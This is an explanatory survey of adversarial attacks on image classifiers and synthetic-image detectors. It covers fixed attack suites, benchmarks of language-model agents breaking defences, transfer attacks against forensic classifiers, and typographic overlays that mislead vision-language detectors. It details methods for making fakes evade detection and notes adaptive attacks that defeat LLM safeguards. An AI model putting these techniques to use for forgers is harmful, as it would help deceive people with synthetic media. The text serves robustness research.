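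Even the best CIFAR-10 entry thus misclassifies more than a quarter of small photographs under attacks that change no pixel value by more than eight levels. Progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed or moved elsewhere. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 robust models from this CIFAR-10 leaderboard and found none published after 2024. Their accuracy on unaltered images averaged 87.5%, about 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. For 30 ImageNet models, robust accuracy averaged 46.7% when pixel changes were limited to half the CIFAR-10 maximum.

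### What a fixed suite misses

Several RobustBench entries consist of an existing robust network with something added to it. MeanSparse adds an operation that removes small variations from a network's internal features, and Stable Neural ODE adds a block based on differential equations. The leaderboard's figures make it possible to compare each one with the network it started from:

| Addition | Original network, best known attack | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
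|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, the four networks with additions seemed more robust than the originals, but they were less robust under better attacks. For MeanSparse, the better attack was APGD combined with BPDA, and for Stable Neural ODE it was AutoAttack plus examples transferred from the original network. AutoAttack results alone can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Bunzel names the first MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, but MeanSparse ranks second on the RobustBench leaderboards for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

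A defence can also exploit the goal that the attacks share. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines networks with extra "dummy" classes, which are easier to reach than any real wrong class. Suppose an image of a cat has logits of 5 for cat, 4.8 for "dummy cat" and 1 for dog. An attack can raise "dummy cat" to 5.1, and its loss then indicates success, but if the system treats "dummy cat" as cat, the final answer is still right. To succeed, the attack would have to raise dog above both. Unless adapted, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack push the image towards the dummy class and so greatly overestimate the network's robustness.

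The suite is still useful because it takes little compute to run and a defence that fails it needs no further testing. RobustBench's maintainers describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and invite outsiders to submit better attacks on any entry. Fixed tests of language models have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that none of 12 safeguards withstood stronger, adaptive attacks.

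### Automating the design of attacks

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the manual choice of attacks in a fixed suite with an automatic search that uses AutoAttack's components as building blocks. The search can only combine existing attacks. For a new defence, someone may have to read the code, find the step that blocks the gradient and write a replacement for it.

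*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language-model agents can do that work. It contains 75 implementations of defences. Of these, 24 are homework-style exercises from a Google self-study course, which rewrote published defences as short programs that are easy to analyse. The other 51 are real research code from 46 papers. Carlini and colleagues screened more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code, but they could get the code working for fewer than a quarter of them.

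The agent receives a defence's code, a working function that classifies images, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images within the limit. Anyone can verify a success by running the defence on the altered images, so the task is well suited to automation.

A defence counts as broken when its accuracy under attack is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. The rule is convenient but doesn't measure whether the developers' claim was false. On RobustBench, one adversarially trained network has 86.11% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.47% under attack, so it would count as broken. The network of Mądry and colleagues, at 87.14% and 44.04%, would narrowly pass.

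| Agent | Homework-style code | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Carlini and colleagues published the scores in 2025, and each score is the share of defences that a model broke. Doing well on the exercises did not reliably predict success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the exercises but broke fewer than half as many real defences.

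For an earlier version of the study, they recorded where the agents got stuck. Each agent had to complete four steps: run the defence on an image, make the calculation differentiable, try a single fast gradient sign step, and extend that into an iterated attack. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. It failed on 20 defences before attempting any attack, because it could not get the code to classify images in a usable form. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

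Better programming would fix those failures, so the 2025 scores probably understate what current models can do. The failures at later steps came more from misunderstanding the attack. In one case the model replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which gave no useful direction. When a gradient existed but was misleading, the model never found a way around it. In *Claudini* (2026), agents went beyond applying known methods and designed new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, although the targets were language models rather than image classifiers.

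## Attacking forensic image classifiers with full access

In 2020, Carlini and Farid applied Carlini–Wagner-style attacks to classifiers that separate synthetic images from real photographs. These classifiers had seemed dependable because they detected images from generators they had not been trained on and still worked on compressed and blurred images. With full access to the main classifier, Carlini and Farid made it label nearly every fake as real by changing a small share of the pixels by a single brightness level.

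### The main target

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, asked whether a classifier trained on images from one generator could recognise images from others. At the time, the most realistic synthetic images came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones.

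Wang and colleagues used 20 copies of one GAN, ProGAN, each trained on a different subject, such as cats or buses. For each copy they collected 18,000 fakes and 18,000 real photographs, for a total of 720,000 training images. They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, to label each image real or fake. During training they blurred some images at random and compressed some as JPEGs.

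The classifier generalised well. Wang and colleagues measured average precision, which, like AUC, needs no threshold, and guessing would have scored 50% in their tests. The classifier scored 99.6% on images from StyleGAN, 84.5% on BigGAN and 70.5% on a method that sharpens real photographs. It also scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after they first wrote the paper. It had some trouble with ordinary processing. On 2,000 JPEG faces from a website, half of them made by StyleGAN, its accuracy was 83.6%, and this fell to 74.9% when they resized the images first.

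Carlini and Farid used the 94,036 test images that Wang and colleagues had released. The classifier's AUC on these was 0.97, and it stayed above 0.94 after JPEG compression and blurring. They attacked 10,000 randomly chosen fakes, each 224 by 224 pixels.

They also attacked the StyleGAN2-generated profile picture of "Andrew Walz", a candidate for the US Congress invented by a 17-year-old student. Twitter had verified the account. The classifier rated the original picture 87% likely to be fake, but rated it 99% likely to be real after an imperceptible change.

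### One score and a threshold

With ten classes, the Carlini–Wagner attack has to compare the target's logit with the highest of the others. A forensic classifier has only one score, f(x), and the only wrong label for a fake is "real". The score can therefore serve as the loss:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Carlini and Farid set the threshold τ to give 5% false positives. They used binary search to find the best c between 0 and 100, running Adam for 1,000 iterations at each value.

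The simpler loss lacks one feature of the original. Carlini and Wagner's loss stops falling once the target class leads by κ, but f(x) can keep falling long after the label has changed. A large c therefore produces a longer perturbation than the attack needs. In the earlier two-pixel example, the margin was 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and the image (0.6, 0.5) lay 0.36 from the boundary. Suppose that this margin is now the forensic score and τ is 0. If the distance term is squared, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack, the attack moves the image by 2.5c. It moves 0.25 and fails when c is 0.1, and it moves 0.5 and overshoots when c is 0.2. With the original loss, every c above 0.144 gave exactly 0.36. The search for c now has to remove the overshoot as well as find a value that works. (Carlini and Farid's printed formula does not square the distance.)

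### The smallest distortion, and what saving the file does to it

The first attack looks for the smallest perturbation. With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, an L2 change of 0.02 cut the true positive rate to 50%, and a change of 0.1 cut it to 0.1%. Carlini and Farid describe the 50% rate as chance performance, but it is well above chance, because guessing at this threshold would flag only 5% of fakes.

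These perturbations are too small to survive being saved in an 8-bit image file, which rounds each value to a whole brightness level. A colour image of this size has 150,528 values. An L2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over them alters each value by about a fifteenth of a level, so rounding restores the original. Saving the altered images as PNG files, which are otherwise lossless, undid the attack.

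Rounding also hindered attacks in other work on forensic networks. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) notes that rounding can sometimes remove a perturbation, and describes an attack by Tondi that produces whole-number pixel values. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (2018) reports that rounding mainly weakened attacks on the network they were made for and had little effect on their transfer to another.

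Carlini and Wagner had repaired rounding damage only after the attack. Carlini and Farid built the limit into the attack itself, using a variant of the L0 attack:

1. Run the L2 attack, but let no value change by more than one level (1/255).
2. Return the pixels that changed least to their original values and freeze them.
3. Repeat until the set of changed pixels stops shrinking.

The remaining pixels have the largest changes, which rounding is least likely to cancel. Carlini and Farid describe the result as flipping at most the lowest-order bit of a pixel. Altered images still fooled the classifier after being saved as PNGs and even JPEGs.

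Changing 1% of pixels in this way fooled the classifier on half of the fakes. Changing 2% fooled it on 71.3% of them, 4% on 89.7%, and less than 11% on nearly all. The attack may work with even fewer pixels, because Carlini and Wagner had needed fewer when they froze the pixels that contributed least to lowering the loss instead of those that changed least.

Rounding to whole colour levels makes the perturbation larger. Changing 1% of the colour values by one level gives an L2 distance of about 0.15, which is still far too small to see but roughly seven or eight times the 0.02 that fooled the classifier on half of the fakes before rounding.

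Carlini and Farid also used the attack to make the classifier label real photographs as fake. This required changing just under 7% of pixels for half of the photographs, compared with 1% for half of the fakes. They found the difference surprising and did not explain it. The threshold may be part of the reason, since a τ that keeps false positives down to 5% leaves most real photographs well within the range classified as real. Even so, someone could discredit a genuine photograph by changing 7% of its pixels by one level, which would not be visible.

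### A fixed budget

The second attack drops c and works like PGD. It makes the score as low as possible within a fixed limit on the perturbation.

The AUC for uncompressed images fell from 0.966 to 0.27 when the attack could change 40% of the pixels by one level, and to 0.0005 when it could change every pixel.

The AUC of 0.27 cannot be compared directly with the result of the first attack, which fooled the classifier on nearly every fake by changing less than 11% of pixels. The first attack only has to bring a fake's score just below τ. Because 95% of real photographs also score below τ, such a fake still scores higher than almost all of them. If every fake scored just below τ, the true positive rate would be zero, but the AUC could still be about 0.95. To lower the AUC to 0.27, the attack has to make fakes score as more real than most real photographs.

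### A patch that works on any fake

The first two attacks need a separate calculation for each image, which takes under 0.1 seconds. The third produces a single patch of coloured noise that a forger can paste onto any fake. Carlini and Farid optimised the patch on 5,000 images separate from the 10,000 test fakes. At each step they pasted it onto another training image and adjusted it to lower the score.

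The patch measures 24 by 24 pixels, about 1% of the image, and sits in the upper left corner in the paper's examples. It cut the AUC from 0.966 to 0.085. Unlike the other attacks, the patch is plainly visible, so a person might notice it and cropping might remove it.

### A change inside the generator

The fourth attack changes how the generator makes the image instead of altering the finished pixels. StyleGAN takes an input z, which controls high-level attributes such as pose and hair colour, and an input w, which controls low-level ones such as freckles. Carlini and Farid looked for a single w that would make the classifier label StyleGAN's images as real for any z.

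They started from a random w. At each step they drew a new z, generated the image, and updated w using the gradient of the classifier's score, backpropagated through the generator. (The printed update adds this gradient, which would raise the score, so the attack has to subtract it.) The resulting w cut the AUC on StyleGAN images from 0.99 to 0.17. The new images differed slightly from the originals but looked just as realistic. A forger can reuse such a w to generate any number of different faces without altering the images afterwards.

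The study reports several starting AUCs because the tests used different images:

| Test of the classifier by Wang and colleagues | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and blur only, all released images | 0.97 | above 0.94 |
| One-level changes to 40% of pixels | 0.966 | 0.27 |
| One-level changes to every pixel | 0.966 | 0.0005 |
| Universal patch | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| Latent-space change, StyleGAN images | 0.99 | 0.17 |

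The 0.95 in the study's abstract is a general figure for almost all existing generators. A fifth attack, made without access to the classifier, was weaker than these four. In a later talk, *Adversarial Examples for Robust Detection of Synthetic Media*, Carlini called the work "four trivial attacks". Three of them adapted known methods, and the latent-space attack was new.

### A classifier that reads frequencies

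Carlini and Farid repeated the lowest-bit attack on a second classifier to check that the weakness was not specific to the first. The second classifier came from *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), by Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues. They converted images with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and found a grid-like pattern in the frequencies of GAN-generated images. They traced this pattern to the way a GAN builds an image, by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of values.

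The pattern was so strong in StyleGAN faces that a linear classifier distinguished them from real photographs with 100% accuracy, compared with 75.8% on raw pixels. A small network with about 170,000 parameters identified which of four GANs had made an image, or that it was real, with over 99% accuracy. Frank and colleagues expected the method to last because it relied on a basic property of GANs.

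Carlini and Farid counted an attack as successful only if such a classifier labeled a fake image "real", since a forger gains nothing if it mistakes one generator for another. By changing half of the pixels by one level, they cut the true positive rate on ProGAN images from 99% to 0%. Converting the image to frequencies did not prevent the attack, because gradients can pass through the conversion. Carlini and Farid give no results for smaller image changes against this classifier, so it is unclear which of the two classifiers was easier to fool. Frank and colleagues acknowledge the attack in the final version of their paper.

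### Ten or sixteen times more sensitive

Carlini and Farid concluded that forensic classifiers were far more sensitive to perturbations than classifiers of ordinary objects, but they gave two different ratios. In their results for the smallest-distortion attack, they reported that fooling an ImageNet classifier took an L2 distortion over 16 times larger than 0.02. In their discussion, they said that fooling forensic classifiers took perturbations roughly 10 times smaller, but didn't give the measurements behind that figure.

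The larger ratio seems to rest on an uneven comparison. Carlini and Farid describe the ImageNet classifier as having the same architecture and image size, but they cite Carlini and Wagner, whose matching figure is for Inception v3 on images of 299 by 299 pixels. That figure is a mean L2 distance of 0.32, exactly 16 times 0.02. For the same average change per pixel, L2 distance grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so adjusting for image size reduces the ratio from 16 to about 12.

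The ratio may be too high because 0.32 is a mean, which a few difficult images can raise, while 0.02 is the distance that fooled the classifier on half of the fakes. Or it may be too low, because the ImageNet attack could succeed with any of 999 wrong labels and the forensic attack with only one. A gap of around ten times is plausible, but neither ratio is precise.

A large gap would not be surprising. An object classifier can use shapes that cover much of the image, while a forensic classifier relies on traces too faint to see, and an equally faint perturbation may be able to hide or imitate them.

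### A suspected JPEG artefact

To look for a cause, Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations from 2,000 StyleGAN fakes. The average had a regular structure that lined up with the 8-by-8-pixel blocks into which JPEG compression divides an image. They suspected a JPEG artefact in the training data but had not confirmed it. If the real training photographs carried traces of compression and the fakes did not, the classifier could have learned to treat those traces as a sign of a real image, and an attack could succeed by adding them to a fake.

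Later work makes this more likely. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) list the real images in Wang and colleagues' dataset as mostly JPEGs that were resized and then saved as PNGs, while the fakes were PNGs from the start. They also used GenImage, a newer dataset of JPEG photographs and PNG fakes, to test whether a classifier can learn this difference. A ResNet-50 trained on part of GenImage classified 80.5% of a separate set of uncompressed photographs as real. This rose to 94.8% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. The photographs had no traces of synthesis to begin with, so the removal of such traces cannot explain the rise.

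The experiment does not settle the question for the 2020 classifier. Wang and colleagues had compressed both real and fake images at random during training, which should have made compression a less useful clue. Resizing can also disturb the original 8 by 8 blocks. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) trace the compression problem back to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that the doctored and untouched photographs in a dataset had different JPEG settings.

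### What has replaced the 2020 classifiers

Both classifiers date from the GAN era, before diffusion models became the usual way to generate images from text. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested Wang and colleagues' published classifier on images from four diffusion models. Even without an attack, its AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Retraining it on such images raised its AUC to 0.99. The fakes had the same file format and compression as the real images, so a difference in format cannot explain the improvement. The published classifier is out of date mainly because of its training data, and much less because of its design.

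Many newer classifiers start from a large general-purpose network. One common design adds a small classifier on top of image features from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. Researchers still trained several of these on Wang and colleagues' ProGAN dataset. Guillaro and colleagues instead adapted another general-purpose network, DINOv2, and made 309,102 fakes from 51,517 real photographs so that real and fake images would match in content and format. They report over 90% accuracy even on images from generators absent from the training data.

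Another newer approach trains no classifier. Many diffusion models include an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. An autoencoder tends to rebuild images from its own model more accurately than real photographs, so a low reconstruction error suggests a fake. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked this reconstruction in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. They used 20 steps of PGD, with pixel changes of 1 to 10 levels, either to raise the error directly or to move the image's code as far as possible from its original value.

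Both versions substantially lowered the AUC of three such methods in tests with 300 fakes and 100 real photographs. With these methods, keeping the forensic system secret does little to deny a forger full access, because anyone who generates an image with a freely downloadable model already has the autoencoder that recognises it best.

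## Attacking forensic image classifiers without access

A company that screens uploads for synthetic images can keep its forensic classifier private so that a forger cannot compute gradients through it. The forger can still attack a substitute classifier and hope that the altered images also fool the private one.

### A weaker substitute

Carlini and Farid attacked the classifier by Wang and colleagues without access to it. They trained a substitute on ProGAN fakes and the real photographs used to train ProGAN. The substitute was a ResNet-18, smaller than the target's ResNet-50, and it was not pretrained on ImageNet or trained on blurred or compressed images. (The paper gives the size of the training set as one million images in one place and two million in another.) The substitute's AUC was only 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the target.

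Carlini and Farid ran their lowest-bit attack on the substitute classifier and reduced its AUC to 0.003. The same altered images reduced the target's AUC to 0.22, so a forger evidently doesn't need a substitute as good as the target. They considered this transfer attack the most realistic of their five.

The attacker still had to know that a forensic classifier was in use and roughly how it worked. Carlini and Farid think this is a fair assumption, because a defence should not depend on keeping its existence secret. But their substitute and the target were also both ResNets trained on ProGAN images, so the experiment can't show how well the attack would work with a substitute that had a different design or was trained on another generator's images.

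### RAID

Eddoubi and colleagues set out to make adversarial images that transfer more widely, and published them as a test set called RAID. They attacked seven forensic classifiers at once by maximising the average of their losses:

maximise (1/7) · Σₘ lossₘ(x + δ, y)
subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here lossₘ is the cross-entropy loss of classifier m, and y is the correct label. Averaging the losses favours changes that work on several classifiers. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises one classifier's loss by 5 per unit but lowers the losses of two others by 3 each. The average change is −0.33, so the attack darkens the pixel, although an attack on the first classifier alone would brighten it.

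With cross-entropy loss, classifiers that the attack has already fooled can dominate the average, which wastes some of the perturbation. The loss changes by only 0.01 per unit of logit when a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, but by 0.99 when that probability is 0.01.

RAID starts from 4,800 real photographs. Four text-to-image models (Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL, and DeepFloyd IF) each made a fake from every photograph's caption, bringing the total to 24,000 images. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked every image with PGD, APGD and the Common Weakness Attack, which is designed to transfer from a group of models. They ran each attack at limits of 8, 16 and 32 brightness levels out of 255, producing 216,000 adversarial images.

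Three of the seven classifiers use features from CLIP, and the other four are convolutional networks. Before the attack, their AUCs ranged from about 0.7 to 0.99. The table gives each classifier's AUC under PGD at a limit of 16/255. The middle columns cover attacks computed on one of the other six classifiers, and the last column covers attacks computed on all of the other six together.

| Target | Attacked directly | Most effective single source | Least effective single source | Other six together |
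|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Wang and colleagues) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 modified to keep fine detail | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 on patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| ConvNeXt, trained on reconstructed images | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| CLIP, final features | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| CLIP, features from several layers | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
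| CLIP, trained on reconstructed images | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

Images made for a single classifier worked well mainly against classifiers of a similar design. Images made for any one of the three CLIP classifiers cut the AUC of the other two to 0.20 or less, but left the first two ResNets at 0.93 or more. Images made for either of those ResNets cut the other's AUC to 0.06 or less.

Attacks could also transfer in only one direction. Attacks on the modified ResNet reduced ConvNeXt's AUC to 0.08, while attacks on ConvNeXt left the modified ResNet's AUC at 0.89. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) also reports asymmetric transfer. It trains a network once to alter synthetic images so that they evade detection, then uses the network on images from other generators and against other classifiers.

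For six of the seven targets, attacking the best single source lowered the AUC more than attacking the other six classifiers together. But a forger without access can't tell which source will be best, and a bad choice can have almost no effect. The combined attack brought every target's AUC below 0.5, with a range of 0.05 to 0.45 at the smallest limit and 0.01 to 0.31 at the largest. It worked about as well on images from 11 more generators.

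Random noise of similar size reduced the AUC by only 10% to 16% on average, compared with 65% to 87% for the attack, so the attack did not work simply by degrading the image.

Two features of RAID make these figures overstate a forger's chances. The first is that it also perturbs real photographs to make them look fake, which a forger normally cannot do. Suppose a fake scores 0.8 and a real photograph scores 0.2, and the attack can move any score by 0.35. Altering both images changes the scores to 0.45 and 0.55, which reverses their order. Altering only the fake changes the scores to 0.45 and 0.2, so the fake still ranks higher.

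The other is the size of the perturbations, which Eddoubi and colleagues do not call imperceptible. The altered images averaged 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47 at the three limits on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

### Why passing RAID proves little

The published images were made with all seven classifiers, so a fair test needs others. Eddoubi and colleagues tested nine. Four were simple classifiers that they trained on top of existing networks, and their AUCs fell from between 0.82 and 0.89 to between 0.65 and 0.75 at a limit of 16/255. The other five were recent published classifiers:

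| Classifier | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Every classifier got worse, but seven of the nine stayed above 0.5 at 16/255. The attack was much weaker here than in the earlier tests, probably because most of the earlier targets were closely related to one of the other six.

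A classifier that fails on RAID has failed against images made without any knowledge of it. An attacker who knew more about the classifier could use the same images or find better ones, so failure is good evidence that it is not robust. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because images that fool other classifiers may not fool that one. For example, the ResNet-50 by Wang and colleagues had an AUC of 0.94 on images made to fool a CLIP classifier, but 0.00 on images made to fool the ResNet-50 itself.

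All the results above come from the PGD images, but PGD was not the strongest of the three attacks that Eddoubi and colleagues compared. On left-out classifiers at a limit of 8/255, PGD reduced the AUC by 71% on average and the Common Weakness Attack by 86%. A classifier that does well on the PGD images may therefore still fail on another part of RAID.

RAID stores its altered images as PNG files. Rounding pixel values undid the smallest perturbations in the 2020 attacks, but it changed no AUC here by more than 0.01 because these perturbations change pixel values by many levels. RAID is meant as a worst case and omits the lossy compression that uploaded images usually undergo. In a separate test, moderate JPEG compression had little effect on the attack against the four convolutional classifiers. For the three CLIP classifiers, it reduced the drop in AUC caused by the attack from 87–98% to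 45–67%.

### Attacks that survive social-media processing

In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested whether adversarial images still fool detectors after the processing that social networks apply. They simulated this processing because the platforms' terms restrict such uploads and the platforms can change how they process images. Typical processing shrank each image to 75% of its size and applied JPEG compression at quality 50. Severe processing blurred the image, halved its size, compressed it at quality 20 and added noise.

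They attacked four classifiers, two built on CLIP and two convolutional. RAID includes the same designs. The test set had 1,500 images, half of them real. As in RAID, the attacks altered both halves. No pixel changed by more than 8 levels. The table gives the average AUC over all four classifiers. The paper's main results differ from its appendix for four of the five attacks, so the figures in brackets are averages from the appendix.

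| Attack | No processing | Typical | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| PGD on one other classifier | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| PGD on the other three together | 0.00 (0.14) | 0.16 (0.43) | 0.50 (0.54) |
| The same with random transformations | 0.00 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.09) | 0.28 (0.44) |
| One perturbation for all images | 0.08 (0.37) | 0.41 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.55) |
| Up to 500 queries to the target | 0.74 (0.65) | 0.66 (0.64) | 0.57 (0.57) |

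Some of the differences are large, but the attacks rank in the same order in both sets of figures. The most effective attack randomly transforms the image, for example by resizing it, before computing each gradient. This resembles EOT and yields perturbations that don't depend on exact pixel positions. After typical processing, the average AUC under this attack was below 0.1 in both sets, compared with 0.80 for unattacked processed images.

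Severe processing weakened the attack considerably, but it also weakened the classifiers. Even without an attack, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.56 for the modified ResNet and from 0.86 to 0.47 for ConvNeXt, so a forger might need only to degrade the image to evade them.

The classifier that uses CLIP's final features withstood severe processing much better: its AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. This may be because CLIP describes what an image shows more than its finest details. But the two CLIP classifiers were very vulnerable to attacks made on each other. PGD on one cut the other's AUC to 0.18 or 0.08, depending on which one was attacked, while PGD on ConvNeXt left their AUCs at 0.81 and 0.62.

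Many classifiers use the same public copy of CLIP, so a forger can attack CLIP itself. *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* (2026) does this by moving a fake's CLIP features towards those associated with authentic images. The attack doesn't need the parameters of the classifiers built on top of CLIP, so keeping only those parameters secret gives little protection.

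### Commercial classifiers

Published tests of commercial classifiers are small. Eddoubi and colleagues submitted 50 real photographs, 50 fakes and adversarial versions of those fakes to two services, Sightengine and HIVE. Both services labelled all the real photographs correctly. Sightengine caught 66% of the original fakes and none of the adversarial versions. HIVE caught 60% of the originals and 44% of the adversarial versions, a difference of only eight images.

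Mavali and colleagues tested HIVE on 200 images, using the attack with random transformations on all four of their own classifiers:

| Largest pixel change | AUC | Fakes caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 99% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 62% |
| 8/255 | 0.77 | 30% |

HIVE's developers confirmed the results before publication. The attack damaged HIVE much less than the academic classifiers, whose average AUC it had cut almost to zero. Some of the damage came from altering real photographs. On one of the two datasets, at the larger limit and HIVE's recommended threshold, the service still labelled 82% of the fakes correctly but only 69% of the real images.

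Without an attack, HIVE caught nearly every fake in one study and 60% in the other, so a commercial classifier's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. RAID's images are crops of 256 by 256 pixels, and its fakes have been compressed to match photographs from the web, which probably makes them harder to recognise. The services may also have changed between the tests.

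### Raising the reconstruction error

Reconstruction-based methods, which treat a low reconstruction error as a sign that an image is synthetic, have no trained classifier to copy. Demchenko and colleagues attacked three of them:

- **AEROBLADE** measures the error with LPIPS, which compares two images by the features that a neural network computes from them.
- **HFI** subtracts the error for a blurred copy of the image, so that a plain background, which is easy to reconstruct, does not make a photograph look synthetic.
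- **RDD** also compares the image with a rotated copy, because rotation makes a fake harder to reconstruct but has little effect on a photograph. Its full version adds a second score from the generator's diffusion model.

The attack comes in two forms. If E is the autoencoder's encoder and D is its decoder, they are:

latent attack: maximise ‖E(x) − E(x + δ)‖
pixel attack: maximise LPIPS(x + δ, D(E(x + δ)))

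The latent attack works because the decoder tends to rebuild an image poorly when the image's code has moved far from its original value. Neither form of the attack uses anything specific to AEROBLADE, HFI or RDD.

The attack altered only the fakes, which came from Midjourney v5, Flux.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, so the results are more relevant to a forger than those for RAID. The AUC of all three detection methods generally fell to 0.5 or below once the attack could change pixels by 3 or 4 levels. RDD was slightly more robust than HFI, and HFI was more robust than AEROBLADE. The pixel attack was more effective than the latent attack but changed the images more. With changes of up to 3 levels, the LPIPS distance from the original was about 0.38 for the pixel attack and 0.24 for the latent attack.

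The attack transfers between the three methods because they all rely on an autoencoder's reconstruction error and classify an image as real when that error is high.

Transfer between autoencoders is less obvious, and it matters because a defender can use several and keep the lowest error. Suppose the method calls an image synthetic when its lowest error is below 0.04, and three autoencoders give a fake image errors of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06. Raising only the first error to 0.07 is enough to evade detection, since the lowest is then 0.05. If the second error were 0.03, the attack would have to raise it too. Demchenko and colleagues found that attacking one autoencoder weakened detection with the others and with all three together, but they do not fully explain why.

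Light JPEG compression or blurring made the altered fakes slightly easier to detect. Stronger processing did not help, because it made the detectors less accurate.

The main experiments used only RDD's image score, but its second score can help the defender. In a test on 100 Midjourney images, the second score was close to chance on unaltered fakes but improved as the perturbation grew, because the attack had moved the images away from anything the diffusion model would produce. Including this score offset much of the latent attack's effect but little of the pixel attack's. Neither attack was designed to evade it, so an adaptive attack might remove the benefit.

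### Vision-language models

Some newer forensic classifiers are vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and produce a text answer. They can explain their classifications, and a human reviewer can check those explanations.

In *JECA^2*, Qian (2026) attacked one of these, SIDA, with full access and a limit of 8/255. The attack draws the model's attention away from the edited part of a photograph. It made SIDA label 80.3% of correctly detected fakes as real, compared with 73.5% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 72.8% for PGD. These rates are low for direct attacks on an undefended model, so stronger attacks probably exist. The rate rose to 87.2% when the attacker could also alter SIDA's internal representation of the question, which only an insider could do.

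After a successful PGD attack, SIDA often classified an image as real but still described signs of editing in its explanation. GPT-4 rated how well the explanations supported the verdicts, giving an average score of 2.31 out of 5 for PGD and 4.15 for the full version of Qian's attack.

The attack transferred only moderately. Images made to fool SIDA also fooled FakeShield, another forensic vision-language model, 38.5% of the time. Qian also reports 45.2% for an attack on two models together, but one of them was FakeShield, so that figure does not measure transfer to an unknown model. Three closed general-purpose models, now several generations old, were fooled 12% to 18% of the time, compared with 3% for random noise.

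A model that can read is also open to an attack that needs no gradients. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, placed visible text or logos on images to suggest the wrong answer. They tested three specialised forensic models, two with downloadable weights and two commercial ones, with random words as a control. For the commercial models, these were the results on one of the two datasets:

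| Model | Fakes caught, no attack | Caught fakes then labelled real: random words | Caught fakes then labelled real: most effective overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 4% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 7% | 40% |

The gap between the last two columns indicates that the models respond to what the overlay means, not just to the part of the image it covers. It was even easier to make the models label real photographs as fake. Of the real photographs that each model had first labelled correctly, the most effective overlay made GPT-5.4 label 80% as fake and Claude Sonnet 5 label 97% as fake.

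For the three models that could answer with or without reasoning first, the attack succeeded more often with reasoning in 42 of 48 comparisons. The models sometimes cited the misleading text as evidence in their written reasoning. A person would notice these overlays, so the attack mainly threatens systems that screen images automatically.

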